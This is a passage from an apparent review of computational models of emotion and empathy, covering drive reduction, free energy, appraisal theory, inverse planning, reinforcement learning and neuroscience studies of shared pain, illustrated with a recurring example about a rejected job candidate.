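With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive of an animal that is short only of water is the square of the shortage. If the animal is 4 units short, drinking one unit brings a reward of 16 − 9 = 7. If it is 1 unit short, the same drink brings 1 − 0 = 1, and if it is not thirsty, the drink brings 0 − 1 = −1. The formula thus reproduces the familiar fact that water is worth more to the thirsty. Less obviously, if the animal that is 4 units short of water is equally short of food, the drink brings a reward of only about 4.3, because hunger now accounts for much of the drive.

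The theory can explain some behaviour that begins before any need arises. Researchers repeatedly gave animals a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same, because warming up early kept it closer to its set point and was therefore rewarding.

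This is a theory of what animals will work for. It becomes a theory of valence only if we assume that a falling drive feels good, and experiments on choices and temperature don't test that assumption. The theory also explains the value of a drink of water much better than the value of a job. Ben's wages would buy food, but much of his disappointment is probably about his standing and his plans, and nobody knows the set point for those.

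### Free energy and active inference

Keramati and Gutkin point out that their drive can also be read as surprise, in a technical sense. The surprise of an observation is −ln p, where p is the probability that the animal's model of the world assigns to it. An observation with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 about 4.6. If the model assigns a high probability to the states in which the animal can survive, then avoiding surprise is much the same as staying alive. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have built a general theory of the brain on this idea.

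A brain usually can't compute surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it observes. Friston's proposal is that it works with a related quantity, free energy:

free energy = surprise + the gap between the current belief and the belief that the evidence supports.

The gap is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise.

Suppose Ben is still waiting, with his chance of success at 0.8, when a thin envelope arrives. This employer sends thin envelopes to 90% of the candidates it rejects and 10% of those it hires. The probability of a thin envelope was 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so its surprise is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. Given the envelope, Ben's chance of success is only 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. If he still believes it is 0.8, the gap between his belief and the evidence adds about 0.52, and his free energy is about 1.86. Once he revises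 his belief to 0.31, the gap is zero and his free energy falls to 1.35.

Ben can also reduce surprise by acting, for example by applying for jobs he is likely to get. Active inference is the theory that perception and action both serve to reduce free energy. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, which extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory, likewise interprets choice and learning as ways of minimising surprise.

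Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli's *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (2013) identifies valence with the rate at which free energy changes. A state is pleasant while free energy is falling and unpleasant while it is rising. Ben should therefore feel bad when he sees the envelope and begin to feel better as he takes in the news.

That is plausible, but good news can produce the same numbers. If the candidate who gave herself a 0.2 chance receives a thick envelope, which goes to 90% of those hired and 10% of those rejected, her free energy also jumps to 1.86 and then falls to 1.35. By this calculation, she should at first feel as miserable as Ben, even though the letter delights her.

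The usual remedy is to also build preferences into the model, by giving high probabilities to the outcomes the agent wants. Bad news is then "surprising" in a way that good news is not. Some such addition seems necessary. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* explains that studies of perception suggest people enjoy predicting successfully, but in gambling tasks the direction of the error matters, and people enjoy being wrong if they have won more than they expected.

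In *Deeply Felt Affect* (2021), Casper Hesp and colleagues connected valence to action. Their agent keeps an estimate of how far it can trust its own model when deciding what to do. Valence is positive when this confidence increases and negative when it decreases. They simulated a rat that learns where to find a reward in a T-shaped maze and then has to cope when the reward moves to the other arm.

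The two accounts make different predictions about Ben. If he knows exactly what he will do next, Hesp's account implies that the rejection need not hurt much, while Joffily and Coricelli's implies that it should hurt for as long as free energy is rising. Hesp's account also implies that someone who gets the job and then has no idea how to do it should feel bad. An experiment could measure confidence and surprise separately and check which one people's ratings of their feelings follow. Both papers relied on simulations, so neither has a figure to compare with the 47% that Rutledge and colleagues report.

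### Why a number for happiness does not tell grief from boredom

A widow and a man bored in a waiting room might both rate their happiness at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the happiness equation returned 30 for each, it would be accurate but would miss nearly everything that distinguishes their feelings. A newspaper could relieve the man's boredom, but no pleasant event would replace the person the widow misses. Measuring arousal as well wouldn't reliably distinguish them, since grief can be as quiet as boredom.

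The equation also doesn't fit grief well. Suppose we score a death at −10. If it comes without warning, the expected value is 0 and the prediction error is −10, which with Ben's weights gives 0.5 × (−10) = −5. If it follows a long illness and everyone expected it, the prediction error is 0 and the expected value gives 0.3 × (−10) = −3. A sudden death may well be a greater shock. But with a forgetting factor of 0.61, either figure would shrink to less than 1% of its size within ten further events, and people mourn for much longer than that.

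Modellers can fairly reply that Rutledge and colleagues built their equation to model people's ratings of their own happiness, so it hasn't failed if it doesn't identify emotions. They can also add terms to the equation. When Rutledge's group applied it to a task with a partner, in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, the best version had separate terms for receiving less than the partner and receiving more. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* calls this version the "guilt-envy" model. Joffily and Coricelli use both the direction and the acceleration of free energy to distinguish states such as hope, fear, relief and disappointment. Eldar and colleagues leave open whether an anxious mood might represent momentum in bad outcomes specifically, which would give anxiety its own running average.

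The reply is convincing about the equation's purpose. The added terms are a more limited success, because the guilt-envy model still returns a single rating. The model can show that envy made someone less happy, but a lost bet could have produced the same rating. To distinguish the widow from the man in the waiting room, a model would have to return more than one number, and some of its output would have to describe what the feeling is about and what the person now wants to do. Even then, it might not explain why grief is felt at all.

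## Models that infer another person's emotions

The happiness equation returns a single number, so it could not distinguish a widow's grief from the boredom of a man in a waiting room. Appraisal theory, which explains each emotion by how the person evaluates an event, offers a way to distinguish them. The widow's loss matters a great deal to her and she cannot reverse it, while the man cares little about the wait and could leave.

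Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch explain in *Computationally Modeling Human Emotion* that appraisal theory appeals to programmers because AI programs already represented the beliefs, desires and intentions that appraisals are about. An appraisal program takes a description of an event and of someone's goals and beliefs, and computes appraisal variables such as how desirable the event is, how likely it seemed, who is to blame and whether the person can still change the outcome. It then converts these variables into a named emotion and its intensity.

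### Disappointment as a rule

Many programs take their list of emotions from a 1988 book by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, whose theory is called OCC after their initials. It distinguishes 22 emotions, partly by whether the person is reacting to an event, someone's action or an object. The simplest rules for generating an emotion use a threshold. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (2025) describes a program that generates joy whenever an event's desirability exceeds a set value.

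Disappointment needs a longer rule because it depends on what the person hoped for earlier. An illustrative version in the spirit of OCC is:

- if the person wanted event E, with a desirability d greater than 0,
- and gave E a probability p greater than 0 before the news,
- and now believes that E will not happen,
- then the person feels disappointment about E, with intensity p × d.

For Ben this gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, and for the doubtful candidate 2. The subtraction rule gave the same sizes, but now the emotion and what it is about are also specified. The conditions also exclude some cases. If a burglar takes something worth 8 to Ben, the subtraction rule gives −8 again, but Ben isn't disappointed, because he had not been hoping for anything. A further rule that includes blame would add anger if Ben suspects the panel of favouring an insider, so he can be both disappointed and angry about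 the same letter.

Marsella and Gratch built EMA (short for "emotion and adaptation"), a program to follow emotions as they change. Their example is an actress who was rehearsing when a dove flew in through the window. In about 2.6 seconds, she went from backing away, to readying her umbrella as a weapon, to trying to help the bird. EMA keeps a record of an agent's beliefs, goals, plans and probabilities, and recomputes the appraisal variables whenever the record changes. It also averages recent appraisals into a mood, and this mood affects which emotion the agent responds to.

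The response, which psychologists call coping, can also change the record. If the agent has a lot of control over the outcome, EMA favours planning and acting. If neither the agent nor anyone else can do much, it favours changing the agent's own goals or beliefs. Ben cannot change the panel's decision, but he can persuade himself that the job was nothing special. If he lowers its value from 10 to 3, the disappointment rule yields 2.4, although nothing has happened since the letter arrived. Marsella and Gratch concede that EMA makes this too easy, because it can revise one belief or goal without working out the effects on related ones.

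EMA can also appraise an event from another agent's point of view, as Ana has to. But it can represent others' beliefs only in a limited way, so it does not model embarrassment or similar social emotions.

### Inferring Ben's expectations from his actions

Suppose Ana knows that Ben values the job at 10 but thinks he gave himself a 0.5 chance of getting it, when he actually gave himself 0.8. She infers a prediction error of 0 − 0.5 × 10 = −5, but his was 0 − 0.8 × 10 = −8. Her mistake is about what Ben believed, so a better theory of disappointment would not correct it.

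She can correct it by considering what he did. Say she starts by finding it equally likely that he was confident (0.8) or doubtful (0.2), which is why her average is 0.5. She then remembers that he cancelled an interview elsewhere while he was waiting. She supposes that a confident candidate would do this 60% of the time and a doubtful one 10% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that he was confident:

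(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86.

Her estimate of the chance he gave himself rises to 0.86 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.2 ≈ 0.71, and she now infers an error of about −7.1.

Inverse planning replaces the guessed figures of 60% and 10% with probabilities from a model of how people choose. The modeller assumes that people usually, but not always, take the action with the higher expected utility. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(λU), where U is its expected utility and λ measures how consistently the person picks the better option. If cancelling is better by one unit of utility, Ben cancels 73% of the time when λ is 1 and 95% of the time when λ is 3. The modeller computes these probabilities for many combinations of beliefs and desires, then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain what Ben did. The modeller considers combinations because dislike of the other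 employer could also explain why Ben cancelled.

People can reason backwards from expressions too. If Ben laughed at the letter, Ana would probably conclude that he had never much wanted the job. Marsella and Gratch call this reverse appraisal, and they found support for it in experiments where people played economic games against agents that EMA controlled.

### Predicting emotions in a game show

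*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) combined inverse planning with appraisal. The setting was the British television show *Golden Balls*, in which two players promise each other to share a pot of money and then secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would always steal, since stealing never pays less than splitting. Players on the show split about half the time.

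The model therefore gives each player three basic preferences: for money, against getting more than the other player, and against getting less. The expected utility of a choice is

Σ P(other's choice) × [w₁ v(money − expected winnings) − w₂ v(advantage) − w₃ v(disadvantage)],

where the sum runs over the other player's two options. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ vary from player to player, and v is a kind of logarithm, so that each extra dollar counts for less. If Arthur splits a $100,000 pot and Bella steals, he has no money and a disadvantage of $100,000. If he steals and she splits, he has $100,000 and an advantage of the same size.

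Three further weights represent concern for reputation. Arthur is on television, so he may care what viewers will conclude about his first three preferences. The model therefore includes the viewers' inference in its simulation of the player's decision. For each choice, the simulated player works out what an observer would infer and adds the value of that impression to the choice's utility.

From one choice, the model infers all six weights and the player's belief about the opponent. Human judges drew very similar conclusions. When Arthur split, they thought he cared less about money, was more averse to taking an unfair share, and was more concerned about not appearing greedy than if he had stolen.

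The model then computes 19 appraisal variables, which are of four kinds:

- how much the player values the outcome,
- how far it differs from what the player expected,
- how it compares with what would have happened if the player had chosen differently,
- how it compares with what would have happened if the opponent had.

Houlihan and colleagues used people's ratings to fit the rules that turn these variables into emotions, rather than writing the rules themselves. The 554 participants each looked at eight games and rated how strongly a player would feel each of 20 emotions. The resulting definitions are readable. For example, gratitude increases when the opponent could have taken the money and didn't.

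They tested the model on the ratings of another 1,512 people, who judged 20 invented players. Each player had a photograph and a short description, such as a software engineer at Google or a city councilman about to run for higher office. They measured agreement with Lin's concordance coefficient, which is stricter than correlation because it equals 1 only if the predictions match the ratings exactly. Ana's guesses about Ben's distress, which correlated perfectly with his ratings but were only half as high, have a concordance of 0.4.

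| Model | Agreement on the emotions | Agreement on how a particular player differs from a generic one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| No inference from the player's choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Money as the only preference | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The simpler models score fairly well in the first column, largely because winners and losers are so easy to tell apart. But the money-only model cannot explain why observers expected a player who split and took half to be about as joyful as one who stole and took twice as much. It also largely missed envy, guilt, gratitude and respect.

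The second column is a harder test. Observers expected the engineer to feel more envy than the councilman after being cheated by an opponent, because they thought the engineer cared more about not being taken advantage of. Only the full model reproduced such differences to any useful extent. Its agreement of 0.439 is modest, but the observers often disagreed about how a player's job should change the prediction, so no model could match all of them. The model also relied on other people's ratings of what each of the 20 players probably cared about and expected, rather than inferring these from the player's description.

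### Appraisals from a learning agent

The appraisal variables in the game-show model depend on preferences that the researchers chose for one game. Another approach derives them from reinforcement learning, so that the same formulas apply to any task an agent can learn. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposed that all emotions are manifestations of one learning signal, the temporal difference error. This is the reward just received plus the value of the new situation, minus the value the agent had expected. Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen (2023), in *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning*, used it to compute two of four appraisals. If we write the error as Δ and leave out the learning rate, the formulas are:

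- suddenness = 1 − the share of past occasions on which this outcome followed,
- goal relevance = the size of Δ, ignoring its sign,
- conduciveness = 0.5 + 0.5 × Δ, with Δ limited to between −1 and 1,
- power = the average value of the available actions − the value of the worst one.

Suppose the job is worth 1 to Ben, so that his error is −0.8, and one in five of his earlier applications failed. He then scores 0.8 for suddenness, 0.8 for relevance and 0.1 for conduciveness. His score for power is 0 if there is nothing he can do. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, then matches this profile to a table by the psychologist Klaus Scherer, which describes each emotion in terms such as "high" and "very low". Ben's profile fits despair, but with more power it would be closer to rage.

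Oddly, the power formula implies that a person can gain power from an option he would be foolish to take. If Ben can either request a review worth 0.4 or do nothing, his power is 0.2. If he could also send the panel an insulting email worth −1, the average value of his options would fall to −0.2, but the worst value would fall further, to −1, so his power would rise to 0.8, four times what it was.

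Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 11 short stories about people using technology. In one, someone with no computer skills loses the internet connection during an online exam. Readers rated the main character's emotions. The model's predictions came from a learning agent trained on a small simulation of each story. For seven stories meant to evoke quite different emotions, the model accounted for 65% of the variation in readers' ratings, and for 92% when readers had to match each story to a single emotion. For four stories about anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, the figures were 29% and 62%. The researchers attribute the 29% to how little the ratings varied, because readers found all four characters upset in similar ways.

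The researchers wrote each story to fit the appraisal pattern of its target emotion, then built the simulated task to represent the story. A good fit therefore shows that readers recognise the patterns, for example that helplessness distinguishes despair from rage. It is weaker evidence that the learning agent could work out the emotion in a situation nobody had designed for it.

Four variables also seem too few. The model has identical profiles for sadness and anxiety, and its profiles for fear and despair differ only by 0.01 in suddenness. The two emotions in each pair appeared in different experiments, so the model never had to distinguish them. Scherer's theory has 14 appraisals, including whether an event violates the person's own standards, and the researchers acknowledge that an accurate model will need more than four.

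*Simulating Emotions With an Integrated Computational Model of Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hilpert and colleagues, 2024) treats emotion as a process that continues throughout an interaction. It reports that its model predicted and explained how happiness, boredom and irritation emerged in experiments with people. According to the University of Jyväskylä's *Researchers developed a model that allows a computer to understand human emotions* (2024), a computer could use such predictions to give a novice more instructions when an error message makes them anxious. An expert, who knows how to fix the error, is more likely to be irritated by the lost time.

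Two members of that team have since taken a different approach. Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, object that rules such as "if goal reached, then joy" label an event without explaining how the feeling arises. Their agent has no emotion labels. Its affect is the sum of two quantities it already needs to act: how far it is from its goal and how promising its best available action is. In one simulation, the agent's goal is to throw a six. Not having one counts as −5, and success is worth 1. When the agent learns that it may throw the die, its affect rises from −5 to −5 + 1/6, or about −4.83. A six takes it to 1, and any other number returns it to −5.

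In this simulation, hope only makes an unpleasant state slightly less unpleasant, whereas the happiness equation put Ben 2.4 above his baseline while he waited. The difference may come from the scale, since the distance can contribute up to 5 and the prospect at most 1. Hilpert and colleagues chose simple formulas as a starting point and have so far run only simulations, so it is not yet known which account fits people better. Their model also represents affect as a single number again, so it has the same problem with the widow and the bored man.

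### Observers' predictions and actual feelings

All these models of Ana's task represent cognitive empathy. Some philosophers object that we often see an emotion directly and don't need to infer it, but this objection is less plausible when Ana hears of the rejection before she sees Ben.

A larger problem is that the main tests compare the models with other observers. Houlihan and colleagues say they did not test whether anyone's predictions were true, and MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes the result as a model of how observers reason about emotions, not of how people feel. The players were invented, so there were no actual feelings to check. If everyone expects thieves to feel guilty but most thieves feel fine, a model that scores perfectly on these tests will wrongly predict guilt, a mistake that an empathic accuracy task would reveal.

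Some evidence suggests that appraisals also help predict what people say they feel. Houlihan and colleagues cite earlier research in which a program received human ratings of 6,000 real-life events on 25 appraisal variables. It chose the emotion the person had reported, out of 14, in 51% of cases, compared with about 7% for random guessing. But people supplied the appraisals, which is the part Ana finds difficult.

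*PAIR* (2026) comes closer to her situation. It describes a conversational program that estimated users' feelings from what they told it. Its estimates of valence correlated at 0.68 with the users' own ratings. The average error was 1.68 points when the researchers scored the words from a standard list, 1.33 with a language model alone, and 1.20 when the language model also worked through a set of appraisals. Most of the improvement thus came from the language model's reading of the context, and the explicit appraisals added a little.

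This matters because models like Houlihan's need a list of the relevant goals before they start. Bayes' rule can change the probability of goals on the list but can't add new ones, because a goal with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If Ben wanted the job mainly to live near his sick father, and Ana's model contains only salary and status, it can't infer his main reason however long she watches him. A game show avoids this difficulty because the rules and the size of the pot describe nearly everything at stake. Houlihan and colleagues accept that most social situations are much harder to describe.

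Language models can pick up goals that nobody listed, because people mention them. But *Appraisal Theory-Informed Emotion Prediction* (2026) found that the models predicted too often that a person's emotion would stay the same, and that evidence of a violated expectation tended to mislead them when given alone. Inferring what the person had expected contributed most to accurate predictions.

If Ana knew all of Ben's goals and estimated his expectations accurately, she could predict his disappointment correctly, but the prediction would not determine what she does with it. Houlihan and colleagues note that people often act to produce particular emotions in others, for good or bad reasons. Given the figure of −8, Ana could decide to visit Ben tonight, and a recruiter with a bad contract to fill could decide to call him.

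## Models of sharing another person's feelings

A recruiter who works out how disappointed Ben is need not feel any of it himself. To model affective sharing, we have to add a step in which the observer's estimate of the other person's feeling changes the observer's own. The simplest version uses a fixed fraction s:

change in Ana's feeling = s × estimated change in Ben's feeling.

If s is 0.3 and Ana infers an error of −5, her feeling changes by 0.3 × (−5) = −1.5. Ben's actual error was −8, so her feeling would have changed by −2.4 if she had known how confident he was. Any mistake in her inference affects the feeling she shares. The fraction s differs from the concern weight λ, which is how much Ben's outcomes count in Ana's choices.

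This equation meets only some of Singer's four conditions. Ana's state resembles Ben's, and her estimate of his state caused it, but the figure −1.5 does not show that the feeling began with him. If Ana also had good news of her own, worth 1.5, the two would cancel out and her state in the model would be neutral, whereas a real friend would probably be pleased for herself and sorry for Ben.

The omission matters more if Ben shares Ana's feelings too. Her shift of −1.5 then lowers his mood by another 0.45, which lowers hers by a further 0.135, and so on. Ben's original shift is ultimately divided by 1 − s², so −5 becomes about −5.5, or about −26 if s is 0.9. If Ben knows that Ana's gloom comes only from his own, he can stop the loop by disregarding it.

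### Prediction errors about other people's rewards

A vicarious prediction error is the difference between what happens to someone else and what the observer expected to happen to them. It may differ from the other person's own prediction error. Suppose Ana privately gave Ben a 0.2 chance of getting the job, although she knew he gave himself 0.8. When he doesn't get it, her vicarious prediction error is 0 − 0.2 × 10 = −2, but her estimate of his disappointment is 0 − 0.8 × 10 = −8, which is the value to use in the sharing equation.

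Lockwood, Apps and colleagues (2016), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy*, studied errors of the −2 kind. People in a brain scanner chose between pictures that paid out with different probabilities. Depending on the trial, the reward went to the participant, to another person or to no one. The standard model of such tasks, which Gueguen and Cutler (2025) write out, updates the value of the chosen picture after each result:

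new value = old value + α × (reward − old value).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how much a single result changes a picture's value. If a picture has a value of 0.5 and then pays 1, its value rises to 0.7 with α at 0.4 but only to 0.6 with α at 0.2.

Participants learned to win rewards for the other person, but more slowly than for themselves. This slower learning may be specific to money, since people seem particularly good at learning to protect others from harm. Activity in part of the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep behind the forehead, followed the prediction errors only when participants played for the other person. Participants who scored higher on trait empathy learned faster for the other person.

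A later study, *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning*, complicates that last result. Participants with more cognitive empathy did better when playing for others (a correlation of 0.30) but had lower learning rates (−0.26). A lower learning rate can help because even the better picture sometimes gives no reward, and a learner with a high α will abandon it too readily. So we can't treat a high learning rate as a sign of strong empathy.

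It is also unclear how much feeling these errors involve. A vicarious prediction error shows that someone is following another person's gains and losses, which is necessary for sharing that person's feelings but not sufficient. An accountant, for example, can track a client's gains and losses closely without being moved by them.

### How a stranger's help changes the response to pain

How much people share another person's feelings depends partly on their experience with that person's group. In *How learning shapes the empathic brain*, Hein, Engelmann and colleagues (2016) paired Swiss men with strangers the men believed were of Swiss or Balkan descent. People of Balkan descent are a large minority in Switzerland, and their presence is politically disputed. In the scanner, the men saw signals that one of the strangers was receiving a painful shock. The anterior insula, one of the regions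 in Singer's pain studies, responded more strongly when the victim was Swiss.

The participants then expected to receive shocks themselves. On each of 20 trials, a stranger could give up five francs to spare the participant a shock, and he did so 15 times. The helper had a typical Balkan name for 20 of the men and a typical Swiss name for the other 18. Afterwards, all the participants watched two new strangers, one from each group, receive shocks. The insula now responded more strongly to the Balkan man's pain than before, but only in participants whom a Balkan man had helped.

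Hein and colleagues explain this with prediction errors. They scored help as 54 and a refusal as 6, took each man's earlier impression of the helper's group as his starting expectation, and computed

error = 0.3 × (outcome − expectation).

Someone who starts at 24 has an error of 0.3 × (54 − 24) = 9 the first time he receives help, and someone who starts at 36 has an error of 5.4. Help is more surprising when it comes from someone we expect little from, so it should produce a larger change. The participants whose brains responded most strongly to these errors did tend to show the largest increase in their response to the pain of Balkan people.

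The size of that relationship is uncertain. Hein and colleagues report that the error signal in the first five trials accounted for 62.5% of the differences between participants, but their regression table lists a standardised coefficient of 0.63 for this single predictor, which corresponds to about 39%. A further analysis suggested that one or two acts of help were enough to predict the change, though they advise against taking the exact number too seriously.

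The prediction errors in this experiment concern the help a man receives, not the pain he later watches. The help seems to have raised s in the sharing equation for a whole group of people. That equation treats s as a constant, so describing how s changes would require a second equation.

### Learning from other people's reactions

People may also adjust how much they share by watching how others react. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, tested this in four studies, the first with 52 young women in Beijing. Each woman began by watching videos of a stranger's hand receiving painful or painless electrical stimulation. After each video she rated how she felt, from 0 (nothing) to 100 (extremely bad). The average of her ratings for the painful videos was her baseline. She then completed 48 trials, which had the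 following steps:

1. She watched a video of someone receiving the stimulation.
2. She predicted how bad another observer, the demonstrator, would say she felt.
3. She saw the demonstrator's rating.
4. She watched the same person receive the stimulation again and rated her own feelings.

An algorithm had in fact produced the demonstrators' ratings. For painful videos, half the participants (the high-empathy group) saw ratings well above their own baseline, and the other half (the low-empathy group) saw ratings well below it. In a final session, everyone rated videos of a new person without seeing anyone else's ratings.

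Zhou and colleagues modelled the predictions with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a classic formula for learning from errors:

Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ + α(Dₜ − Pₜ).

P is the participant's prediction on trial t, D is the demonstrator's rating, and the difference in brackets is the observational prediction error. If a participant with a baseline of 50 first predicts 50, the demonstrator's rating is always 65, and α is 0.3, the participant's first three errors are 15, 10.5 and 7.35.

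A second equation links these errors to her own feelings. In outline, it is

Eₜ = E₀ + Σ γ^(t−j) W δⱼ,

where E₀ is her baseline, δⱼ is the error on trial j, and the sum runs over the trials so far. This has the same form as the happiness equation, including its forgetting factor γ. The weight W can differ between positive and negative errors, and between the first and second halves of the session.

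If W is always 0.4 and γ is 0.6, the participant's own rating rises from 50 to 56 and then 57.8, but by the fourth trial it has fallen to 56.6. As her predictions improve, the errors shrink and her rating drifts back towards her baseline. The weights that Zhou and colleagues estimated help to prevent this. In the high-empathy group only positive errors had a reliable influence, and in the low-empathy group only negative ones. Because the demonstrators' ratings varied at random, even a participant who predicted them correctly on average would see some higher than expected. If she ignored the ones lower than expected, her own rating would stay above her baseline. Zhou and colleagues suggest that discounting untypical errors serves to preserve the initial change.

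They compared several versions of the second equation, scoring each on how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for complexity. The version with separate weights scored clearly better than the others, but it is not necessarily a good model. It accounted for 19% of the trial-by-trial variation in participants' own ratings in the high-empathy group and 24% in the low-empathy group.

The experimental effect is more convincing than the fit of the equation. Ratings rose in the high-empathy group and fell in the low-empathy group, and both changes lasted into the final session, with a new person. Participants in the high-empathy group also said they would spend 26 minutes comforting the person in pain, up from 21. The low-empathy group's figure did not change reliably. The researchers did not test whether participants would actually spend that time.

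The main result might simply reflect people's tendency to give large numbers after seeing large numbers. In the second study, 56 women saw ratings that supposedly came from computers. They learned to predict these ratings just as well, but the computers' ratings influenced their own less. Two further studies with human demonstrators reproduced the main result, one with participants alone in a room and the other without the prediction step. Participants' scores on questionnaires about conformity and the wish to make a good impression did not predict how much their ratings changed.

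These controls don't entirely remove the second problem that Bond and Lang raised. A woman who sees another person answer 65 might learn that 65 is the normal way to describe a feeling she would have called 50. The brain scans provide some evidence that more changed than how the women used the scale, because after the learning session the left anterior insula responded more strongly to pain in the high-empathy group and less strongly in the low-empathy group. But the insula also responded to the prediction errors, so its activity isn't a pure measure of feeling. All the participants in the four studies were young women, though the researchers report a successful replication in a somewhat older sample of a different ethnicity.

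### A network that learns to share pain

These models start from numbers that people report or researchers assign to events. Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, instead tried to build sharing from simulated neurons. Their agent is a pentagon that moves around a grid and predicts where each move will take it. Its free energy is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual positions of its corners. When the agent hits a dangerous object, its steering fails, so that a command to go right takes it left. Its predictions are then wrong, so its free energy rises above zero, which counts as pain in the model.

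The researchers set every free energy value above zero to the same number, so the agent's pain is either on or off. Welcome surprises also count as bad, as in Joffily and Coricelli's account of valence, so an agent that unexpectedly moved to a safer square would be in pain.

The network has three groups of spiking neurons, which accumulate input and fire when it reaches a threshold. Forty neurons represent emotions, 50 produce actions and 40 respond to colours. When the agent is in pain, its emotion neurons trigger action neurons that turn it red, and about 200 milliseconds later it sees its own red colour. The learning rule strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. Because the action neurons are still firing when the agent sees the red, the connections to them from the neurons that respond to red become stronger. Connections that the researchers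 set by hand lead from these action neurons back to the emotion neurons. After 100 rounds of training, seeing another red agent activates the neurons that represent the agent's own pain.

Action neurons that respond both to acting and to seeing the same act are mirror neurons. To tell self from other, Feng and colleagues added anti-mirror neurons, which fire when the agent acts but stop firing when it only observes. When the agent sees a companion in pain, its pain neurons therefore fire, but it does not turn red. Feng and colleagues call this preliminary self-awareness, though that is a generous term for a difference in firing patterns. The difference does let the network represent whose pain it is, which the number −1.5 could not.

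In the rescue task, one trained agent is in a safe zone with a switch, and a second is trapped in a danger zone. When the second agent gets hurt, it turns red, and the first agent's pain neurons begin to fire. Eventually the first agent touches the switch by accident, which opens a passage. The second agent escapes and recovers, and the shared pain stops. This relief serves as a reward, so the first agent learns to go straight to the switch. Feng and colleagues based the task on an experiment in which rats learned to free trapped companions.

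The simulation shows that relief from shared pain can teach an agent to help, even when the programmer specifies no reward for rescue. It does not show that helping requires shared pain, because it did not include an agent without the empathy network for comparison. The first agent also could not look away from its companion. Looking away would have brought the same relief as rescuing it.

### Ratings, signals and brain responses

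"Sharing" means different things in these models. Zhou and colleagues' equation predicts the rating someone gives after watching a video. In Lockwood and colleagues' model, the part that concerns the other person is a learning signal, the difference between two numbers. For Hein and colleagues, the shared feeling is a response in the insula, and in the spiking network it is the firing of 20 simulated neurons.

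Any of these could occur without the others. *The anatomy of empathy* (Lockwood, 2016), a review of the brain research, explains that scientists often use similar brain responses to one's own and other people's experiences as a proxy for empathy. They usually need a questionnaire to check such a proxy. Hein and colleagues found that men with a stronger insula response to the Swiss stranger's pain scored higher on empathic concern (a correlation of 0.39). But empathic concern need not involve any shared feeling, and the questionnaire they used, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, has no scale for affective sharing. The correlation is therefore better evidence that the insula response is related to caring than that it measures shared feeling.

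### Whether sharing arises by default

The spiking network shared pain partly because its perception neurons responded the same way to its own redness and to another agent's. Some people think humans share feelings for a similar reason. On this view, Ana's brain learns from her own life to predict which situations are good or bad for her. Ben's rejection looks a lot like a rejection of her own, so the same learned model evaluates it as bad, and she feels worse. Empathy would then be a side effect of learning about oneself and would not have had to evolve separately.

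The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that competent learners distinguish between similar things. Tofu and feta look alike, but someone who has eaten both does not expect them to taste the same. Ana has just as much opportunity to learn that a rejection letter addressed to Ben does her no harm. Byrnes concludes that lasting empathy needs a dedicated mechanism.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule shows how quickly sharing by resemblance could disappear. Suppose Ana has learned that a rejection is worth −10, and she now sees someone else's rejection for the first time. She predicts −10, but nothing bad happens to her, so the error is +10. With α at 0.3, the rule changes the value of "rejection" from −10 to −7 and the value of "someone else's" from 0 to +3. Her prediction for someone else's rejection is now the sum, −4, and after one more such experience it is −1.6. If Ana also keeps being rejected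 herself, "rejection" eventually settles at −10 and "someone else's" at +10, so she predicts 0 when someone else is rejected and no longer shares the feeling.

This calculation depends on a learning rule that corrects errors. The spiking network's rule only strengthens connections between neurons that fire in the right order, so seeing a companion turn red would, if anything, reinforce the association, and sharing could survive. But human brains evidently correct many of their errors, and the participants in Hein's experiment responded differently to the same shock depending on who received it. If they learned to distinguish Swiss from Balkan pain, they would presumably also learn to distinguish their own pain from everyone else's.

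Neuroscientists have a related disagreement. *Minimalist Social-Affective Value for Use in Joint Action* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2016) contrasts an "extended common currency", in which the brain values social and other outcomes with the same machinery, with "social-specific value", which uses separate machinery. The evidence is mixed. Lockwood describes an experiment in which part of the anterior cingulate cortex responded to the value of rewards for another person but not to the participant's own, while the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, did the reverse. In another experiment she describes, the ventral striatum responded more when participants watched a likeable contestant win a game than when they watched an unlikeable one win, and it also responded when they played the game themselves. Neither result settles the dispute about origins, because a brain could develop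 specialised regions through learning or inheritance.

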